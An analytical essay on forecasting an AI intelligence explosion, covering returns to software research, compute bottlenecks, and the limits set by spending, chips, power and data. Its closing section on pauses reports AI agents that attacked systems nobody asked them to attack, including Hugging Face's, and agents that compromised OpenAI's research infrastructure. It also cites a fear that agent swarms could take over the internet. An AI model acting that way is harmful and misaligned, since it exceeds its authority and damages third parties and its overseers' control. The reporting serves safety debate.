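Forethought's range for how much software can improve before reaching its limits is mostly guesswork, as Forethought itself says. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms have cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of about 700 since 2019, and even the bottom of Forethought's range is more than a thousand times that. Some parts of the software will reach their limits much earlier. If a piece of low-level code already gets half of what the chip can deliver, AI can at most double its performance. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves what it is good at and progress then stalls until it can improve the rest.

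An explosion would pass its fastest point long before it reached the ceiling on software improvement. In Forethought's model, *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches that ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, and acceleration ends. That is roughly a hundredfold improvement if the ceiling is 11 factors of ten away, the middle of the range. Software keeps getting better after that, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* starts at 2.4, acceleration continues for more than half the distance.

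Even the lowest ceiling in the range would leave room for superintelligence as some forecasters define it. Forethought cites Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate that a million-fold gain would bring a thousand times as many AIs, each thinking four times as fast and much more capable than before. If the AIs started out matching the top human experts, they would end up ahead of those experts by about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one. AI Futures Project's threshold for superintelligence is a lead of twice that gap.

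The time each round of AI improvement takes also slows progress. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to find better methods, train a new AI with them and put it to work. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that if each round takes a fixed time, capability can't become infinite by any particular date, however large the gains are. That would require the length of a round to shrink towards zero.

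Frontier training runs can take three months or more. Companies could shorten each round of improvement by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by using efficiency gains to finish training sooner, though it is unclear how far either approach can go. A minimum round length would rule out an infinite rise but still allow a very large one. If each round took a month and made software ten times more efficient, a year would add 12 factors of ten, more than the 11 in the middle of Forethought's range.

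## Can automated researchers make up for scarce computing power?

A company that automates its researchers still has the same number of chips. Machine learning researchers mostly find out whether an idea works by training a model with it, and the chips limit how much they can train at once. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run. They could plan their experiments better, but only up to a point. After that, each discovery would need more experiments than the last, because ideas get harder to find, and progress would slow. Erdil is skeptical of a software-only singularity largely because of this objection. Its strength depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra computing.

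### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is 2, a company whose labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to chips responds by using 2% more chips per researcher. If σ is 0, it uses the two in fixed proportions whatever they cost, as a taxi firm needs one driver for each car on the road. The usual formula assumes that σ stays the same however much of each input a company has:

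*R* = [γ × *K*^ρ + (1 − γ) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*R* is research effort, *K* is the computing power available for experiments, and *L* is labour, whether by people or AIs. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much computing matters relative to labour. The exponent ρ is another form of σ. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *R* = *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ).

Suppose the weights are equal (γ = 0.5) and automation raises *L* from 1 to 1,000 while *K* stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or just under 2. If σ is 1, it rises to the square root of 1,000, or about 32.

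| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.7 | 4.5x | 5x |
| 0.83 | 10x | 32x |
| 1 | 32x | no limit |
| 2 | 266x | no limit |

Any value below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort, but the ceiling can be so high that it hardly matters for years. At 0.83, a company could still do ten times as much research with a thousand times the labour.

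Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combined this formula with the growth equation for software to work out when automated research leads to a runaway. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies, and the returns to research, *r*, must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* must exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when the weights are equal. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2 can't be compared directly with this threshold because it already includes a deduction for fixed chips. If σ is below 1, a runaway happens only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

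### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a simpler version of the same argument, called Amdahl's law. The parts of a task that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole task can go. If a research project takes 95 days of thinking, coding and analysis and five days of waiting for experiments, AI could make it at most 20 times as fast, because the five days of waiting would remain even if AI did the other work instantly. If AI did the 95 days' work only ten times as fast, the project would take 14.5 days, a speedup of about seven.

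Amdahl's law assumes that a job always needs the same mix of work. Tadepalli derives a more general ceiling for when people remain the bottleneck because AI can do only some of the tasks. If AI does a share *a* of the tasks and has unlimited computing, research capacity can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *a*)^(1/(1 − σ)), where σ is now the elasticity between tasks. With 95% of tasks automated and σ at 0, this gives Amdahl's limit of 20. With σ at 0.5, the limit is 400, because researchers can do much more of the work that takes few resources and less of the work that takes many. For example, a team that can't run a large experiment might analyse its earlier results far more thoroughly.

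OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort as AI does the rest. It already calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

### Why one study gives two answers

Most estimates of σ come from industries that have little in common with AI research. Epoch AI has used a figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing to argue that a software-only singularity would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands. The estimates also count workers without allowing for them becoming more intelligent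 or thinking faster. Both are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't show what the right one is.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI research itself. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they measured how research computing per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. In their first version, the scarce input is computing power and σ is 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace chips. In the second, the scarce input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

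The same history produces both results because chips got cheaper while models got bigger. If the price of computing falls to a tenth while the largest models come to need a hundred times as much of it, each calculation becomes ten times cheaper but each full-scale experiment becomes ten times more expensive. Over the decade, AI companies moved their spending from salaries towards chips. If they were buying calculations, they shifted towards the input that had become cheaper, as companies do when one input can replace another. If they were buying full-scale experiments, they spent a growing share on an input that had become more expensive, which suggests they couldn't manage without it.

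Neither version is reliable. If the first were right, allowing for the size of training runs should not change the result, but doing so changes it completely. Calculating chip prices differently also lowers the first estimate to 0.89, just below 1, although with equal weights the ceiling would still be around 300 times today's research effort.

The second version has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-scale experiments each company could run never changed, and they warn that their estimate could be badly wrong if it did. The one-third ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, though the two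 estimates may define research differently. An incorrect ratio would distort the result only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote a 2026 paper with Cunningham and other economists that calls the pair's findings on σ inconclusive. In a reply to critics, Whitfill added that σ might not stay constant. If it fell below 1 during an intelligence explosion, progress would accelerate rapidly for a time and then slow down.

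### Getting more from the same chips

People who expect an explosion mostly accept that chips are scarce and argue that better researchers need fewer of them. One way is to choose better experiments. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good at this as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. AI has since shown some of this skill, called taste, on TasteVal. An explosion would need taste to keep improving, though, because a single sixfold gain would speed up progress only once.

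Companies with few chips already have a strong incentive to develop research taste. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose researchers invented methods called MLA and GRPO. It points out that a trick that helps everybody equally leaves a tenfold gap in computing power unchanged. DeepSeek's ideas show that good researchers can make important discoveries with modest resources, but not how much more they would have found with ten times the chips.

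Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a company that can predict full-scale results from tests a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. But if that skill stays constant, it doesn't change the conditions for a runaway, because it raises the starting level without adding growth. To change them, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at these predictions. Ideas whose benefits appear only at scale, as the transformer's did, would be the hardest to find this way.

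The most important reply to the objection about chips is that better software lets each chip do more. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs in the formula then double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the condition for a runaway is again that *r* exceeds 1.

A sceptic can answer that researchers need to test ideas on models close to the frontier, and the frontier moves as algorithms improve, so an experiment that uses 1% of a company's chips will still use 1% afterwards. Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ on this point, and past trends give Davidson's view some support. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips (four- or fivefold a year against about 3.3-fold, on figures Cunningham and colleagues cite), so the number of near-frontier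 experiments the world could run has been falling. Davidson argues that algorithmic progress would have slowed over the past ten years if those experiments were the bottleneck. This is strong evidence that σ is not zero but weaker evidence against a value such as 0.7, because companies were also hiring quickly, and the extra researchers may have made up for the missing experiments only while the shortage was mild.

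Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, mainly because he finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress less than tenfold. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and on what superintelligent researchers could do, such as optimising every part of the software and stopping failing experiments early. But anyone who thinks AI research is mostly running experiments can accept a ceiling below tenfold. Davidson allows for that possibility, and puts the chance of an explosion despite the shortage of chips at 10–40%. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute in under a year without new hardware.

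### Evidence from inside the companies

Researchers at AI companies behave as if chips were scarce. At OpenAI, they have to apply to senior executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company told the newspaper that those who didn't work on language models often got no credits, or too few to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that the company was neglecting long-term research. The complaints may reflect OpenAI's priorities as much as its total supply of chips.

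An accidental experiment in August 2026 is more informative. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready for most of the freed chips. They could switch models within days, although OpenAI's figures don't show whether they learned as much from the other models.

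The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached its highest level in August since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that use of its coding agents and its supply of computing both grew over the same period, so it's unclear which caused the increase. Naam's comparison, in which AI use per researcher grew far faster than the number of experiments, suggests that chips limit how many experiments people run. But these counts don't distinguish a five-minute test from a week-long training run.

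OpenAI's survey of what staff would give up to keep their coding agents allows a rough estimate of how much they value computing power. The median answers were 30% of a team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. If σ is 1, these losses reduce research effort equally when computing has a weight of about 0.59 (0.7^0.59 and 0.6^0.41 are both about 0.81). OpenAI's spending in 2024 gives the same weight. Whitfill cites a report that the company spent $1 billion on research computing and $700 million on salaries, so computing made up 59% of the total. The agreement is partly luck, since the survey medians come from separate questions and the spending is two years older. Still, both figures suggest that computing matters somewhat more than people. With that weight, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise research effort about 17-fold, compared with 32-fold if the weights were equal.

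The calculation had to assume a value for σ because the survey measures how researchers value chips and colleagues today, not how quickly chips would become more valuable if labour were a thousand times as plentiful. Repeating the survey as the agents improve would help, because if σ is below 1, staff should increasingly prefer losing colleagues to losing chips.

METR had little confidence in its finding that no bottleneck would stop progress at Anthropic within twelve months. Its estimate that the pace has doubled is more useful here, because Cotra infers from it that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before, which can be compared with the formula. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, extra labour alone can't even double research effort, so either σ is higher or the company's supply of chips for experiments also grew faster. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right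 because of the redactions.

### Ten times the agents on the same chips

Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment that would randomise labour and computing across teams and could measure σ directly if the differences were large enough. The table shows how much research effort would rise if a team had more labour and the same chips, with labour and computing weighted equally.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
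|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.46x |
| 10 | 1.8x | 3.2x | 4.3x |
| 100 | 2.0x | 10x | 30x |

Doubling a team's labour would show almost nothing, because the three outcomes differ by less than 10%, and differences in talent or luck between teams would hide a gap that small. A tenfold increase would separate them clearly. No company would hire ten times as many people for a trial, but it could run ten times as many agents. It would have to count the chips the agents run on separately from those reserved for experiments, and judge the teams by how much their discoveries improved a full-sized training run. If teams with ten or a hundred times the agents kept finding improvements that worked at full size, the objection about chips would be much weaker. If their results levelled off at about twice those of the other teams, a software-only explosion would be very unlikely.

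Outsiders could get some evidence about σ from how companies divide their chips between agents and experiments. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies track this division, along with researcher headcount and the share of research spending that goes on capital. Once agents do most of the thinking, each improvement in their efficiency makes labour cheaper relative to experiments. The formula then implies that a company should devote a growing share of its chips to agents if σ is above 1, and to experiments if σ is below 1.

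The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research computing that runs coding agents does not show that σ is above 1. Agents had only just become good enough to take over work from people, so the share would have risen steeply from almost nothing whatever σ was. A better test is whether the share keeps rising after agents have taken over most of the coding and analysis.

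## How long can spending, chips, power and data keep growing?

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Companies achieved this mainly by buying more chips, but also by buying chips that do more per dollar and letting training runs last longer. None of these trends can continue indefinitely. The world economy grows by a few per cent a year, so spending on chips can't multiply every year for long, and a company that trained one model for a whole year would miss better methods that appeared in the meantime. Forecasts that extend recent trends into the 2030s therefore depend on when growth in each input slows.

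### Epoch AI's 2024 study and the trend since

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It measured their size in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, and the trend pointed to 2×10²⁹ by 2030, ten thousand times as many. The paper considered four possible limits: electricity, chips, data and the "latency wall". The latency wall exists because training consists of many steps that have to happen in order, and each takes a minimum time, so beyond a certain size a run takes too long however many chips it uses.

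For each limit, they estimated the largest training run that supplies in 2030 would allow. The largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ in mid-2025. The last column below shows when the record would reach each estimated size if it kept growing fivefold a year from there.

| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) | When the trend gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ | 2027 to 2030 |
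| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ | 2028 to 2031 |
| Data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² | 2028 to 2033 |
| Latency | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² | 2030 to 2033 |

The researchers thought a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and the trend reaches that size in early 2029. Their forecast still looks attainable. Companies now publish so little about training that the largest run so far may have used much more compute than Grok 4's. The researchers expected electricity to run short first and chips second. They mostly set aside the question of whether companies would invest the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

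### Money

Companies have since invested that much. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend a total of $720–740 billion over the whole year.

The nearest financial limit is the cash these businesses generate. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at those four and Oracle was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter. Its trend lines showed this happening at Alphabet, Google's parent, in early 2027 and at Meta in the second half of 2027, but both companies reached that point sooner. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, summarising a Financial Times report, Alphabet, Meta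 and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter. A year earlier, they had $36.4 billion left over.

All five companies are profitable and can still borrow if they run out of their own cash. They issued $218 billion in bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The article also reports a Bank of America estimate that their capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, leaving them about $163 billion short of cash.

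Anthropic's experience suggests that lenders are willing to finance AI's growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips that Anthropic planned when its yearly revenue was under $9 billion. Investors put up $34.5 billion for the chips. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stopped paying, and lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the $30 billion. They required 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which had no guarantee and would be repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for now, but the guarantee is weaker than it looks. Broadcom sells the chips, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt both Anthropic's ability to pay and Broadcom's ability to cover the losses.

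Stock analysts expect spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it at $416 billion in 2025, $777 billion in 2026, and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion each year from 2027 to 2030. The table below estimates the resulting supply of computing. It starts from 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit). Both figures, and the assumption that a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year, come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The calculation also assumes that AI chips take a constant share of the spending and that none wear out.

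| Year | Capital spending | World's AI computing at year's end | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $416 billion | 20 million | 3x |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 52 million | 2.6x |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 112 million | 2.1x |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 197 million | 1.8x |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 297 million | 1.5x |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 440 million | 1.5x |

On these figures, growth halves by 2029 even without a crisis, because spending stops rising. But analysts have been far too cautious before. In January 2026 they expected about $485 billion of AI spending for the year, and by July they had raised that to about $730 billion, according to Reuters figures cited by the technology site TNW (2026). Alphabet alone expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027.

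The leading AI companies can also increase their computing faster than the world's supply grows for a while, by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. If those two kept quadrupling their computing each year while the world's supply grew 2.5x a year, they would need all the world's AI chips by about 2029. Epoch AI calculates that to sustain fourfold growth after that, capital spending would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of what the world economy now produces in a year. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop at that point, because steady spending would still add chips every year and the chips would keep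 improving.

### Chips and memory

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Weak signs of further slowing may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The shortage is mostly in high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and advanced packaging, the step that joins the two. Epoch AI had singled out both in 2024. Memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63%, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Three companies supply most of the world's memory, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies see their power over prices as unprecedented, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). Buyers wait one to two years for high-end memory. *The IEA Weighs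 in*, an energy newsletter, reports that manufacturers are expanding existing factories modestly and planning few new ones.

Scarcity raises prices. The price of renting AI chips had been falling about 30% a year, but in the first months of 2026 Todd recorded the first sharp rise, of 30% in four months. If that continued, the table above would be too optimistic, because a dollar would buy less computing each year instead of more. Late delivery also slows growth. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the planned $50 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*.

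The new chips can do more useful work than their raw computing power suggests. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a tracker of recent trends, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6x. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at once. A memory shortage would therefore limit the number of automated researchers much less than the number of large experiments they could run.

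Shortages like this usually end, because high prices pay for new factories. Given the waiting times and the manufacturers' caution, the shortages of memory and packaging will probably limit growth through 2027 and perhaps 2028, and matter less after that.

### Electricity and the grid

In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency forecasts that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency expects $4 trillion of further investment by then and warns that shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment will persist "in the coming years".

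The IEA's forecast implies that growth in computing will slow markedly. Its earlier update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, forecasts that the electricity use of AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 1.25x a year. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that chips' computing per watt grows about 1.28x a year. At these rates, computing would grow about 1.6x a year, close to the rate implied by the analysts' spending forecasts for 2029.

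However, that rate is the agency's forecast average for the five years, and AI facilities are growing much faster now. The agency tracks 93 purpose-built AI sites. Their capacity rose tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, and will reach about 50 gigawatts when they are complete. So either growth is about to slow sharply or the forecast is too low.

The case for a steep fall is that electrical equipment takes years to arrive. Buyers wait two to three years for transformers and five for gas turbines. A turbine ordered at the end of 2026 would arrive around the end of 2031, so equipment already on order largely determines how much gas power data centres will have in 2030. New transmission lines can take three to five times as long as the renewable plants they serve, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. In Texas, Northern Virginia,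 Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more electricity than the grids can now supply at their peak, and the IEA says some will never go ahead. To avoid the queue, companies have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power plants, but they are building only 5.6.

Epoch AI estimates that a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts, which will probably be available by 2030. The IEA expects about 120 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity by then, about 90 of it for AI. Epoch AI estimates that training uses about a third of AI's power, which would be 30 gigawatts. A company with a fifth of that would have the 6 gigawatts it needed, spread over several sites. A run ten times larger would need far more power than any one company could expect to get, unless chips became much more efficient. Electricity is therefore likely to be the tightest physical limit from about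 2028 to the early 2030s, roughly when Epoch AI had expected.

### Data

Epoch AI's estimate for data was the least certain of the four. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of text, that this would grow by half by 2030, and that images, video and audio might triple the usable total. Its range implied that companies would run out of new material for larger training runs between about 2028 and 2033.

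Text matters less than it did in 2024, because companies now also train models with reinforcement learning. A model can attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, and its developers can train the next model on the solutions that reach the right answer. This supply of data has no fixed size, but every attempt takes computing power, so the amount of data available depends partly on the supply of chips.

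The method needs problems with checkable answers and environments in which to attempt them, and even OpenAI's agents can't yet build most of those unaided. A task that takes a month to do and longer to judge gives the model feedback only once, at the end. Data from such tasks could stay scarce for years after the supply of coding exercises has become practically unlimited, and nobody has a good way to predict when the shortage will end. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* describes continued growth in data as feasible to the end of the decade. It lists loss of investor confidence, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for an earlier slowdown.

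### What slower growth would do to the pace

If computing power now grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, the rate Cunningham and colleagues assumed, effective compute grows 12x a year. If growth in computing power slows to 1.5x a year and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute grows 4.5x a year. That is 2.2 doublings a year instead of 3.6, so progress slows to about 61% of its former pace.

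But researchers test new algorithms on chips, so algorithms would probably improve more slowly too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the extreme case, in which experimental computing is the only limit on algorithmic progress. In that case, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. In the paper's example, computing growth would fall from two doublings a year to 0.58, or 29% of the old rate, and algorithmic progress and growth in the time horizon would slow in proportion.

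The table applies each case to the seven doublings that take the horizon from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, starting from a doubling time of four months. In the third row, half of algorithmic progress comes from growth in experiments and half from researchers, human or automated, whose numbers keep growing as before.

| Case | Computing | Algorithms | Pace compared with now | Months from 16 to 2,000 hours |
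|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4x | 3x | 100% | 28 |
| Algorithms unaffected | 1.5x | 3x | 61% | 46 |
| Algorithms half dependent on computing | 1.5x | 2x | 45% | 62 |
| Algorithms fully dependent on computing | 1.5x | 1.4x | 29% | 96 |

The same slowdown in chips therefore causes a delay of either a year and a half or more than five and a half years, depending on how well research labour can make up for missing experiments.

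Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers varied the computing but kept the algorithms the same. Horizons rose with computing at about the same rate in both families. This supports the link between computing and horizons, but it doesn't test the assumption that algorithms depend on computing alone. That assumption produces the longest delays and rules out a software-only singularity.

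The delays also depend on how far AI still has to go when spending growth slows, and a milestone reached before then isn't delayed. Using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues moved their projection for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability the delay was seven years, because AI would have further to go when the slowdown began.

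### Soon or much later

Benjamin Todd, who has written about AGI since 2014, concluded from this in early 2025 that powerful AI is most likely to arrive while the computing and labour that go into AI research are growing fastest. Both were growing extremely fast at the time, and OpenAI had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. He expected limits on money, electricity, chip production and the supply of talented researchers to slow that growth between about 2028 and 2032. He argued that if AI can do much of the research by then, progress will continue or speed up; otherwise, it will slow, and the chance of a breakthrough in any given year will fall. He put the two outcomes at roughly 50:50, though his estimate for the first moved between 30% and 80% "depending on the day".

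Forecasts by the AI Futures Project have the shape this argument predicts. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published separate estimates of when an Automated Coder would arrive if nobody deliberately slowed down. Lifland gave a 10% chance of it by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His probability therefore rises by about 15 percentage points a year until 2030, then by about one point a year until 2070. Halstead's forecast has a similar tail, reaching 90% in 2050. Kokotajlo's has almost no tail because he expects an Automated Coder to arrive before growth in the inputs slows.

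To illustrate how severe a slowdown could be, Todd said the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5 if computing and algorithmic efficiency grew 50% a year instead of threefold. That is roughly right if the two together grow by 50%, but if each does, the step takes about seven years. Either slowdown would be dramatic, but the nearly sixfold one would put "much later" in the 2040s and the threefold one in the mid-2030s.

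His argument also leaves out a middle case that now looks quite likely, in which AI speeds up research but the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. If METR is right about Anthropic, the speedup has already begun, as Todd's first outcome requires. But a weak loop only amplifies growth in the other inputs, so AI progress would still slow when growth in spending and chips does.

Todd's deadline could also move if AI keeps paying for its own expansion, and since he wrote, revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) gives the second-quarter figure for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure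 bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its loss grew faster than its revenue, and it cut prices after business customers shifted work to cheaper Chinese models, according to TNW's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*.

Growing revenue can postpone the limit on spending by some years but can't remove it. You and Bye calculate that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the world economy in about six years, which they don't consider a reasonable forecast. They also see signs that growth slowed during 2026, with revenue nearly doubling in the first quarter and then taking about four months to double again. If revenue settled at one doubling a year, the two companies would be earning about $840 billion a year by August 2029. That might sustain capital spending of around $1 trillion a year across the industry,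 but it wouldn't fund spending that doubles every year. The supply of computing would then grow roughly 1.5x a year, as in the worked example.

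## Deliberate slowdowns: pauses, rules and the cost of safety

Companies and governments can choose to slow AI development even without a shortage of chips or electricity. Most near-term forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's, assume that they won't, whether through a government ban, an agreement between companies to limit their pace, or a long pause by a leading developer after an accident. That assumption was easier to defend before the summer of 2026. Since then, OpenAI has twice stopped training its most advanced models, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind have publicly supported a slower pace.

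### From a conditional offer to a public call

In its June report on AI building itself, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a company pausing alone would only change who was in the lead. An agreement would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. A Tom's Hardware reporter concluded in *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* that this is "obviously not going to happen."

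On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

Amodei made the larger request on 12 September and gave two reasons for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take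 over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He did not propose a halt. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said that some of this would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
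3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify that everybody complies.

OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Elon Musk also backed the call. He had signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, which Amodei and Altman had not signed. Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their dangers.

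The two governments that matter most, the United States and China, were hostile to Amodei's proposed slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while China dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook". China had a reason to object, since Amodei wanted to keep restricting its access to advanced chips and to make sure a slowdown didn't let it overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

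### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already slowed part of its work. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It then paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, when the company described the changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic said that month that it saw no need to pause, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026).

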